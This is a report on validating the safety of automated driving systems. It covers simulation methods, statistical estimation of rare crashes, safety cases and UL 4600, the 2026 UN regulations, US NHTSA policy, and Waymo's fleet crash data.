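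Waymo's robotaxi fleet is large enough to reach such distances. By August 2026 it had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But the company kept retraining its software during those miles, and evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company repeats its readiness analysis before safety-relevant software updates. The old miles would still count after a change to the door locks, but a retrained network may behave differently in situations its developers never meant to change, so a company that relied on road miles alone might have to start counting again.

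Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to formal rules after a similar calculation, but supporters of simulation conclude that the miles can be driven virtually. Ten thousand simulators, each covering 30 miles an hour, would drive 270 million miles in about five and a half weeks, and could repeat them after every update. They could also simulate a child running out from between parked cars, which nobody can safely stage with a real child.

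Simulation may also avoid the weakest step in the written chain. In the lane-centring case, engineers could not give a convincing figure for how accurate the detector had to be. Testers who simulate the whole driving system don't need this figure, because they can see whether a detection error leads to a crash. If the safety goal is a maximum frequency of harm, as Warg and colleagues propose, testers could estimate that frequency directly from simulated driving, even for an end-to-end network.

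### From replayed recordings to reactive traffic

The cheapest virtual test plays back recorded sensor data and compares the path the software plans with the path the car took. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the software's output does not change what happens next. Waymo considers it insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

Testers can let the simulated car leave its recorded path while other road users follow the recording, but the replay can then show unrealistic collisions or miss real conflicts. Suppose the recording has the car and a van 20 metres behind it both travelling at 20 m/s. New software brakes at 4 m/s² for something beside the road. The recorded van keeps its speed and hits the car 3.2 seconds later, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. In another recording, a driver makes room for the car to merge. The driver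 will do the same in the replay even if the new software merges so aggressively that a real person would have refused, and the tester will see no conflict.

In a closed-loop test, the software's actions change its later inputs. Other road users may also react, and the test then needs a model of their reactions. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues) uses the intelligent driver model, a formula in which each vehicle speeds up towards a preferred speed and slows down as it approaches the one in front. Simulated drivers who follow this formula are never distracted. A developer can instead train a model on recorded traffic, which may include inattentive drivers, but the driver model is then a learned function too.

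Testers also choose how much of the real car to include:

| Type of test | Real part | Simulated part | Example of a fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | None; engineers test a mathematical model of the function | Everything | A control method that makes the car swing from side to side |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program | Computer, vehicle and traffic | A programming error |
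| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program and the car's own computer, sometimes with sensors or actuators | The rest of the vehicle and the traffic | A computer that responds too slowly |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle | Other road users, and often the sensor data | Brakes or tyres that behave differently from their models |

A program may take 0.1 seconds to make a decision on an office computer and 0.3 seconds on the car's computer. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in the extra time, which is more than the 2-metre margin in the pedestrian example. A software-in-the-loop test could miss this delay. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of ADS testing at several companies, treats the four types as complements to one another and to tests on proving grounds and public roads.

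Vehicle-in-the-loop tests also work with full-size vehicles. According to FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*, Waabi's trucks drive on a physical test track while software adds virtual traffic to their sensor data, and the trucks physically brake for the virtual cars.

### Rebuilt scenes and world models

Software that drives by camera needs images to react to. Traditional simulators draw them much as a video game does, but developers increasingly rebuild real streets from recordings. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving, offers an open-source simulator called AlpaSim for this purpose. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how it turns driving logs into closed-loop tests:

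1. The simulator keeps track of where the car is and places virtual cameras at that position.
2. A neural network trained on the recorded street generates what the cameras would see from there.
3. The driving software receives these images and chooses an action.
4. The simulator moves the car accordingly and starts again from the new position.

AlpaSim checks for collisions and lane departures against a separate geometric model of the road, so a smudge in a generated image cannot count as a crash.

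This method depends on what the original cameras recorded. If the simulated car moves one lane to the left, its view may include the side of a parked van that no camera recorded. Waymo (2026) reports that purely rebuilt scenes break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one.

World models avoid this limit because they generate new sensor data in response to what the car does. They are networks that have learned from large amounts of video how scenes develop. Waymo introduced its own in February 2026, building on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the scene through the car's driving actions, the layout of roads and road users, or written instructions such as a change of weather. They can ask, for example, whether the car could safely have kept going in a situation where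 it actually yielded. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as Waymo's sensors would have recorded it. Long scenes are harder to generate because they take more computation and their quality is difficult to keep stable.

Other companies have also built world models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses one in place of the part of AlpaSim that rebuilds recorded streets. The British company Wayve released GAIA-2 in March 2025, and its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes multi-camera videos of streets in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. GAIA-3 followed in December. James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve built it to evaluate driving systems. Wayve can use it to turn a recorded drive into a dangerous variant,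 or to show the same scene from the camera positions of a different vehicle.

A world model is itself a learned function, so the semantic gap can reappear in the test equipment. The prompt "heavy snow" doesn't specify how much of the lane markings the snow hides or how it scatters the laser light, so the model fills in these details from its training. Waymo's published examples include an encounter with an elephant, with both camera images and lidar data. The model can draw on many real videos of elephants for the camera images. But Waymo presents such scenes as things its fleet never directly observed, so it has no recording of an elephant from its own lidar to compare with the generated one.

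Another risk arises when the simulator shares a model with the system it tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driver, simulator and "critic", a program that evaluates the driving, are all built on the same foundation model. Sharing the model saves effort and improves all three. But if the model has learned nothing about people who use hand-pedalled wheelchairs, the simulator may never generate one, the driver may not recognise one and the critic may not flag the error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that results are not independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors. A billion virtual miles could therefore repeat the same mistake. Waymo does add a separate validation layer in the car, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

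### What makes a simulation a digital twin

Many people call any virtual copy of a street a digital twin, as do Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*. Yongzhi Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, also requires a continuing exchange of data with the physical original. A common classification is based on how the data travel. People update a digital model by hand, a digital shadow receives data from the original automatically, and a digital twin also sends data back. A simulated junction would be a twin in this sense if roadside cameras updated it whenever traffic patterns changed and the results of virtual tests went back to the cars that drive there.

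Liu's framework, published in July 2026, follows this idea. The system takes data from cars and roadside equipment and first aligns them in time. If the traffic light data were half a second ahead of the car data, the simulation would show a scene that never happened. The system then reconstructs the situation, runs the driving software in it and scores the danger. The most dangerous situations go into a library for testers to replay and vary.

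The score comes from a "risk field", which assigns a level of danger to every point around the car. For a nearby vehicle at distance d, the level is

R = e^(−d²/(2σ²)) × (1 + λΔv),

where Δv is the relative speed, λ sets how much speed matters, and σ sets how far the danger reaches. Liu adds terms for leaving the lane, approaching the edge of the road and uncomfortable driving. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and σ is 10 metres, a vehicle 20 metres away has a risk of 0.14. If σ is 20 metres, the same vehicle has a risk of 0.61 and may move to the top of the test list. Liu wants engineers to calibrate such values from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. They would then still be writing down what counts as dangerous, in the form of coefficients.

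Liu tested the framework on simulated city streets with five kinds of hazard: cut-ins, emergency braking, crossing pedestrians, blocked sensors and slippery roads. Driving programs trained with the risk field earned higher rewards and completed their routes more consistently than those trained by other methods. Removing either the risk-based choice of scenarios or the risk term in the reward worsened performance. These results support the risk field as a training aid but provide little evidence about the digital twin, because the experiment had no physical counterpart. Liu leaves validation with real driving logs to future work and warns that a twin that underestimates perception noise can make the safety conclusion overconfident.

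A smaller experiment did compare a virtual vehicle with a real one. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, used one-tenth-scale cars in a laboratory space of 7 by 3 metres, which represented a virtual neighbourhood of 70 by 30 metres with pedestrian crossings and two junctions. Motion-tracking cameras sent each car's position to the simulator, which placed the car in the virtual streets and sent simulated sensor data back, so that a real car could stop for a virtual pedestrian.

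Zhang and colleagues built two virtual versions of the small car. One used a few equations of motion that left out tyre behaviour, inertia and friction. The other was a neural network trained on 92,077 measurements to predict how the car's speed responds to commands. Both followed nearly the same path as the real car on the test track, but the network matched its speed better. A tester who compared only the paths would have missed this difference in speed, which matters when a car has to stop in time.

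The experiment is good evidence that a learned model can capture mechanical effects that simple equations leave out. It covers only control, since the simulator has no camera-based perception. Braking distances for small cars also cannot be scaled up in proportion to speed to predict those of full-size cars. A small car braking at 6 m/s² from 4 m/s, the top speed in the data, stops in 1.3 metres, which the simulator would scale up to 13 metres. A full-size car braking equally hard from the corresponding 40 m/s needs 133 metres.

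### Estimating the rate of a rare crash

Fast simulators do not by themselves solve the problem of rare events. Suppose that one simulated encounter in a million ends in a crash, and a developer wants to estimate this rate p to within 10%, meaning one standard error. With N random runs, the relative error is about

1/√(Np),

so the developer needs about 100 crashes and therefore 10⁸ runs. At one second per run, a single simulator would take more than three years.

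Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correcting for it. If situation x has probability p(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the simulator, a crash in that situation counts with the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimated crash rate is

(1/N) × [w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(x_N)c_N],

where c is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. If a very close cut-in makes up one in 10,000 ordinary encounters but one in ten simulated ones, each crash it causes counts as one thousandth of a crash. On average, the estimate is exactly right, provided that every situation that can lead to a crash also has some chance of appearing in the simulator.

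Suppose the developer makes crashes happen once in 100 runs, and every crash has the same known weight of 1/10,000. About 10,000 runs then produce 100 crashes and an error of about 10%. The same simulator finishes these runs in under three hours.

In practice, the weights are rarely this favorable. If half of all real crashes are of a kind the developer has not thought of, the simulator will produce them only at their natural rate of one run in two million. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99.5% chance that none appears. The estimate is then half the true crash rate, with a misleadingly small error range. If one does appear, its weight is about 1, which raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The method also needs p(x), the frequency of each situation in ordinary traffic. If drivers cut in closely ten times as often as the developer assumes, the resulting crashes will be ten times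 as frequent as estimated.

Traffic with many decisions makes the weights unstable. If a simulator alters the behaviour of surrounding vehicles ten times a second for a minute, a run's weight is the product of 600 ratios. That weight is 0.002 if every ratio is 0.99, and nearly 400 if every ratio is 1.01. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by training the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make hostile moves only at critical moments, when they were likely to matter. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with virtual vehicles around it, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

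Among later work, Liu's framework, which cites the *Nature* paper, ranks situations by risk but does not weight the results, so it can help find failures without showing how often they would occur. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* urges assessors to keep evidence that failures exist separate from evidence of how often they would occur. For example, a developer who finds 50 crashes in a library of dangerous situations has 50 faults to investigate but cannot calculate a crash rate from them.

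NVIDIA researchers and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford instead combine simulated and real results in a framework called Sim2Val, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Into the Omniverse*. Self Driving Cars 360's *Safety in the Loop* summarises an NVIDIA presentation on pairing real tests with simulated tests of the same reconstructed scenarios, so that fewer real tests are needed for a given level of confidence.

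Statisticians use such pairs in a standard method called control variates. Suppose a car brakes hard on 6% of 1,000 real trips. In simulated versions of those trips it does so on 5%, and in a million other simulated trips on 4%. The real trips seem to have been harder than average by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 5%. If the simulator always underreports hard braking by the same amount, the error cancels. The developer needs only about a fifth as many real trips as without the method if real and simulated results have a correlation of 0.9, but still needs three quarters as many if the correlation is 0.5. The method can save many miles of real driving when used to estimate hard braking or near misses, but it helps less with deaths, since the real trips will contain too few to measure the correlation.

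### What the developers would replace

Waabi makes the most ambitious case for simulation. Urtasun distinguishes three increasingly demanding uses for a simulator: catching software bugs, finding out where the system fails, and providing evidence for a safety case. The third requires proof that the truck drives in the simulator as it does on the road. She argues that comparing overall statistics is not enough, because a truck could brake hard equally often in both but for different reasons, such as falsely detecting pedestrians in crowds in simulation and pieces of tyre on the road.

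Waabi therefore builds a digital twin of a recorded drive, lets the same software drive in it for some tens of seconds, and measures how far the two paths diverge. The realism score is

(1 − average relative distance) × 100,

and Waabi reports 99.7%. Urtasun calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. The score is hard to interpret, because she does not define the relative distance. If it compares the gap between the paths with the distance driven, a truck that covers 500 metres could be an average of 1.5 metres away from its real position. This would hardly matter lengthways on an empty road, but sideways it could put the truck in the next lane. The five drives she presents are lane changes and merges, and good agreement in those does not establish that the simulator is equally accurate in an emergency.

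Urtasun wants simulation to reduce the volume of road driving "dramatically". She told Tech Brew (2025) that it would be a very big part of the evidence for the safety of Waabi's trucks. But she proposes simulation as a substitute for road miles, and Waabi still lists well-defined requirements for each capability among its design practices.

Waymo uses simulation heavily but gives it a more limited role. It has driven tens of billions of simulated miles and tests improvements in its simulator before release. It also predicts collision rates by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out. But its twelve release criteria include checks that the system meets stated requirements, and Waymo holds that no single method can evaluate safety alone. It wrote in December 2025 that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce everything its cars encounter when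 they drive alone, and added in August 2026 that simulations may smooth over novel situations. Waymo has a commercial interest in stressing driverless miles, since it has more of them than its competitors, just as Waabi has one in stressing its simulator.

| Developer | Main role of simulation | What the developer keeps alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Waabi | Main evidence for the safety case, in place of much road driving | Requirements for each capability, tests with real trucks |
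| Waymo | Training, tests before release, predicted collision rates | Verified requirements, other release criteria, driverless miles |
| NVIDIA | Closed-loop tests in large numbers, combined with real tests | Assessment against safety requirements |
| Wayve | Generated scenes, including rare hazards, for evaluation | Functional safety, a behavioural safety case |

NVIDIA and Wayve also treat simulation as a supplement. NVIDIA describes safety evaluation as a combination of data, software and processes, with no "silver-bullet" technology. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions simulation testing alongside assessment against safety requirements. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a company cannot just add more data and hope the errors disappear. He thinks even an end-to-end system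 needs a functionally safe architecture that supports a behavioural safety case. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project testing whether world models are valid tools for safety evaluation.

Simulation can also produce component requirements, which some of its supporters hope to do without. In a method that Singh and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed in 2021, the simulator starts with a scenario that the car handles safely. At each moment it adds an error to the car's picture of its surroundings, for example by shifting another vehicle half a metre, and lets the planning software react. If the car comes too close to anything, that sequence of errors is unsafe. After many runs, engineers know roughly which errors the car can tolerate in that scenario, and those limits become the requirement for perception and localisation.

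The number of possible sequences is enormous, so Singh and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. The simulator can ignore vehicles that could not collide with the car and exclude physically absurd errors, such as a car in the sky. It can also skip generating camera images and pass the altered description of the scene straight to the planner, which they expect to make each run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

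This approach addresses two faults in the requirements for learned components described earlier. It includes the planner, which in the Apollo tests determined how much harm a few lost frames could do. It also works with sequences of errors, so it can distinguish a detector that fails for a moment from one that fails for two seconds. But Singh and colleagues turn the results into fixed limits on position error and fixed distances within which the car must detect objects. These limits don't specify how long errors may last, the same omission as in the lane-centring case. Even if engineers included duration in the requirements, they would have to repeat the simulations whenever they changed the planner.

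## The view that only a safety case with fleet monitoring is enough

Waymo combines several kinds of evidence, and Koopman and many other safety engineers also think that no single method can close the semantic gap. These engineers want developers to write a safety case, a document that explains why all the evidence together justifies putting the car on the road, and to keep checking its reasoning against what the fleet encounters there. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms wrote safety cases long before carmakers did.

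### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for safety cases about autonomous systems with learned components. In these cases, a claim asserts that the system or one of its parts has some property, evidence is factual material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. No test can directly support or refute the claim that the car is adequately safe, so engineers break this claim into narrower ones until they have evidence for or against each one. A claim they accept without justification is an assumption.

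Engineers can develop a claim by dividing it into parts, defining a vague term more precisely, calculating a value, or replacing the claim with an equivalent one. Each step needs a side claim to justify it.

The semantic gap appears in one of these steps, when engineers replace "the car has this property" with "the car meets these requirements". Bloomfield and colleagues accept this replacement only with a justification that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Engineers who refine requirements make the same replacement at every level, often without recording a reason. With a safety case, a reviewer can see when the reason is missing, although the reason is no easier to find.

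A defeater is a reason why a claim may fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a recording of the car driving through an occupied crossing. An undercutting defeater only casts doubt on the claim, such as a reviewer's finding that the testers recorded pedestrians only in daylight. Engineers can respond with new evidence, a change to the car or a narrower claim. They can also try to refute the claim by writing a counter-case.

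There is no agreed way to add up the remaining doubts. Suppose the main claim holds only if five narrower claims all hold, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. The probability that all five hold is between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic. In many cases, reviewers simply judge that no significant doubt is left.

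### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases about vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in April 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. It lists topics that the safety case must address, with prompts about hazards that designers tend to overlook, and requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a test course, a number of miles or an acceptable crash rate.

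Because no list of situations can be complete before release, Koopman wants developers to state their assumptions and find out quickly when one is wrong. UL 4600 does this with safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and engineers have to repair the car or the argument even if nobody has been harmed.

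Koopman also argues that a low average crash rate is not enough. A fleet could kill fewer people overall but more pedestrians, or drive in ways that would be considered negligent for a human driver. A safety case can include separate claims about each group of road users and about lawful driving.

Waymo described its own method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro and colleagues, 2023). The main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo separates hazards that arise from the vehicle's architecture (such as a badly placed sensor), from its driving behaviour (such as an unsafe left turn) and from operating the service (such as a passenger leaving a door open). The company expects to update its safety judgement throughout the system's life. Reviewers check whether the argument covers everything it should and whether each piece of evidence is credible. The paper doesn't present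 the full evidence for a particular release, so outsiders can judge Waymo's reasoning but not whether a given version deserved to pass.

### A safety case for yielding to a pedestrian

The car from the earlier examples, which drives in a city at up to 50 km/h, could have a safety case with this main claim: "Within its ODD, the car yields to people who are crossing its path or about to do so, wherever they cross." A much simplified version might contain five narrower claims:

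| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The written definition of yielding matches what people expect. | Requirements: traffic law, expert review, recordings of where people cross | It omits a person whom another driver waves across. |
| 2. Perception reports people early enough for the car to stop. | Requirements: component tests against the stopping-distance formula, for dry and wet roads | Missed frames cluster in low sun. |
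| 3. The whole car yields in the described situations. | Scenarios: track and simulator tests, at crossings and elsewhere | The test pedestrians never hesitate or turn back. |
| 4. Failures are rare across the range of situations the car will meet. | Simulation: many runs, weighted by how common each situation is | The simulator never generates people in hand-pedalled wheelchairs. |
| 5. The first four claims stay true after release. | Road data: hard braking, near misses and crashes | A software update changes the car's behaviour. |

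The semantic gap mainly concerns the first claim. Tests cannot establish that claim if their pass criteria use the same definition of yielding. A car designed like the one in Tempe might pass every test at a crosswalk. Recordings from the road can help because they show how often people cross elsewhere and which of those people the definition leaves out.

The second and third claims can be checked against each other. Component results help locate the fault when the car fails a scenario. If the car passes every scenario but perception misses its target, either the target is stricter than necessary or the scenarios are too easy, and engineers need both kinds of test to notice the mismatch.

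As described earlier, Autoware hit people in 79% of runs when they crossed away from a crosswalk, and this result would rebut the third claim. The developer could repair the software or narrow the main claim to people at crosswalks. The narrower claim might be true, but the car would still be dangerous on any street where people cross elsewhere. A reviewer therefore has to compare the claim's wording with the roads in the ODD.

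For the fifth claim, suppose the developer states that at most one pedestrian crossing in 100,000 makes the car brake harder than 6 m/s². If the fleet encounters a million pedestrian crossings a week, it should average at most ten such braking events a week. After an update, the fleet records 25 in one week. If the claim still held, a count that high would occur by chance in only about one week in 20,000, so the engineers can investigate without waiting for an injury. They still have to find out whether the software, the weather or the pedestrians' behavior changed.

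The choice of indicator also needs evidence. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission presentation on indicators tested with recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Most alarms would still be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. The distance to the vehicle ahead also provides little information about a person stepping off the pavement, so the claim about yielding needs its own indicator.

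### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving, centred on the safety case. It adopted the same technical requirements in two legal forms because countries belong to different agreements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement among countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and serves as a template for national rules.

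| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada, EU, Japan |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | No effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections until about January 30, 2027 | In the UN's Global Registry since June 24, 2026 |

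UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the framework would enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations treaty notice sets a later date for Regulation 185. The regulation enters into force when the six-month objection period ends, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. An official of the responsible working party also named January 2027 in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The technical regulation did not have to wait for an objection period. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted to add it to the registry, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

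A summary of the adopted rules by the law firm Bennett Jones, on Mondaq, describes four main duties for manufacturers:

- They must run a safety management system, a set of audited company processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life. The duties reach suppliers and software developers too.
- They must submit a safety case showing that the ADS presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
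- They must support the case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and they have to show that their simulations are credible.
- They must monitor vehicles in service, report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD.

Vehicles must also record safety data, and the rules assume that the software does not keep learning while the vehicle drives. The safety case can therefore describe a fixed version of the software, but the manufacturer has to revisit the case when it updates the software.

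The rules state what the car must achieve but set no numerical limits on its performance. In the draft that went to the vote, the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and where a collision is unavoidable the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, and Bennett Jones describes the adopted rules as a safety-assurance approach without fixed performance metrics. The older lane-keeping regulation gives a limit of 11.8 metres for the 14-metre cut-in described earlier, but under the new rules the manufacturer has to argue which collisions the car should have prevented.

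GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a clarification of the word "cause" that the engineering association SAE proposed in May 2026. If a car collided with something during testing for approval, the manufacturer would analyse the root cause and, where the ADS had contributed, show how it had dealt with the problem. After release, the reporting process would cover collisions and take account of the law where they happened, so the same behaviour could count as causing a collision in one country but not in another.

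Definitions raise the same difficulty as the word "pedestrian" did in the example safety goal. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours that matter for driving, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The working party left the question for further discussion.

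A British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, also identifies requirements in the text with no specific assessment and assessments with no corresponding requirement. Another British paper considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle that carries it. A supplier could then avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle model, but the paper warns that the requirements may be hard to divide between supplier and carmaker. Japan wants the next phase of work to consider end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect and crash investigators may struggle to find the cause of a failure.

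The working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Meanwhile, a guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version dated November 13, 2026, and the drafters hope for adoption in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China is basing its national regulation on the global draft but adding more detailed provisions.

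### Why American standards must be objective

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues these standards, and its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains the legal conditions they must meet. A standard must meet the need for vehicle safety, be practicable and use objective terms. Its test procedures must also be objective and let a manufacturer make sure that a vehicle complies.

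The requirement that a car present "no unreasonable risk" is hard to turn into an objective standard, because two competent engineers could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the car meets it. An objective rule might require a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop for a dummy that starts 4 metres from the lane and moves at 1.5 m/s. Any laboratory could repeat that test, but a developer could tune the car to pass it, and a pass would show little about how the car responds to a person who runs or turns back. The American approach makes compliance easier to check, but the UN approach can cover more of what people want from the car.

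NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS on March 10, 2026, and expects one or more standards to result. On July 30, the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop performance standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. US support for Global Technical Regulation 26 does not change domestic law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for incorporating all or part of the regulation, and gives written notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations.

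Safety cases may still enter American practice through voluntary guidance. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* invites comments on replacing the agency's 2017 guidance. The docket opened on July 31, 2026, and is due to close a year later. NHTSA plans to draft the new guidance one chapter at a time, and possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, testing methods and monitoring after deployment. The United States could therefore end up with binding numerical requirements but only voluntary safety cases.

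### What fleet records can show

Waymo has the largest body of evidence from cars without human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo gives the same percentage on its own safety page, along with the number of crashes avoided. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate totals behind the comparison:

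| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 | about 94 | about 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 | about 65 | about 9 |

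These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo's count is only about three, the true reduction is between roughly 85% and 99%, allowing only for random variation. In an update covering miles up to March, Waymo (2026) explained that it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of fault. It therefore cannot improve the result by blaming the other driver.

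The main weakness is the human benchmark, which Waymo has to estimate. People do not report every minor crash, so the expected number of injuries depends on a correction for missing reports. The airbag figures depend less on whether someone reports an injury, and they show the same reduction. Together, the figures are strong evidence that the fleet has so far injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same roads.

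They provide much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about three over the same distance.

The totals are also slow to show the effect of new software. The fleet added about 50 million miles between the March and June analyses. If the seven or so pedestrian injury crashes occurred over 270 million miles, a typical quarter would have 1.3. An update that doubled the risk would raise this to 2.6, but the next quarter would still have a better than one-in-four chance of at most one such crash, so Waymo could mistake the worse version for an ordinary or even a good one. An indicator such as hard braking would respond much sooner, provided that it reflects the risk of injury.

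An average can also hide a problem in new conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 5% of its miles in a newly added type of weather, where it crashes as often as human drivers do. If it crashes 86% less often than they do everywhere else, the overall reduction is still 82%. The safety case therefore needs separate claims and data for the conditions the developer has just added.

Government crash reports are more useful for finding defects than for comparing the safety of different technologies. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving driver assistance. These counts cannot show which technology is safer, because they do not include the miles driven. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies under the reporting order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

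A single event can refute a safety claim that averages would not. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor collision, but not with a person under the car. Cruise did not at first tell regulators clearly about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits. Company monitoring is of limited use to the public if nobody else can obtain the recordings.

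### The charge of rationalising a decision already made

By the time a company finishes its safety case, it may have spent billions of dollars and announced a launch date. Critics fear that its engineers will then look for arguments that support the launch. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, so she wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

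The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Good road statistics could encourage the same attitude towards an automated car.

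The UN rules are open to this objection because they set no numerical performance limit that a weak safety case would plainly fail. Relying on company processes could make the problem worse, because a company could follow an orderly process and still train a network that misses people in dark coats. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a plan for an "AI management system" that would regulate AI in vehicles through such processes, without AI tests for each product or new approval for each model update.

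Defenders reply that defeaters and independent assessment exist to counter this bias. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. Such review works only if the assessors know the technology, can see the underlying data and do not depend on the developer's approval for their next contract. If the developer chooses both the objections and the assessors, a weak case can look thorough.

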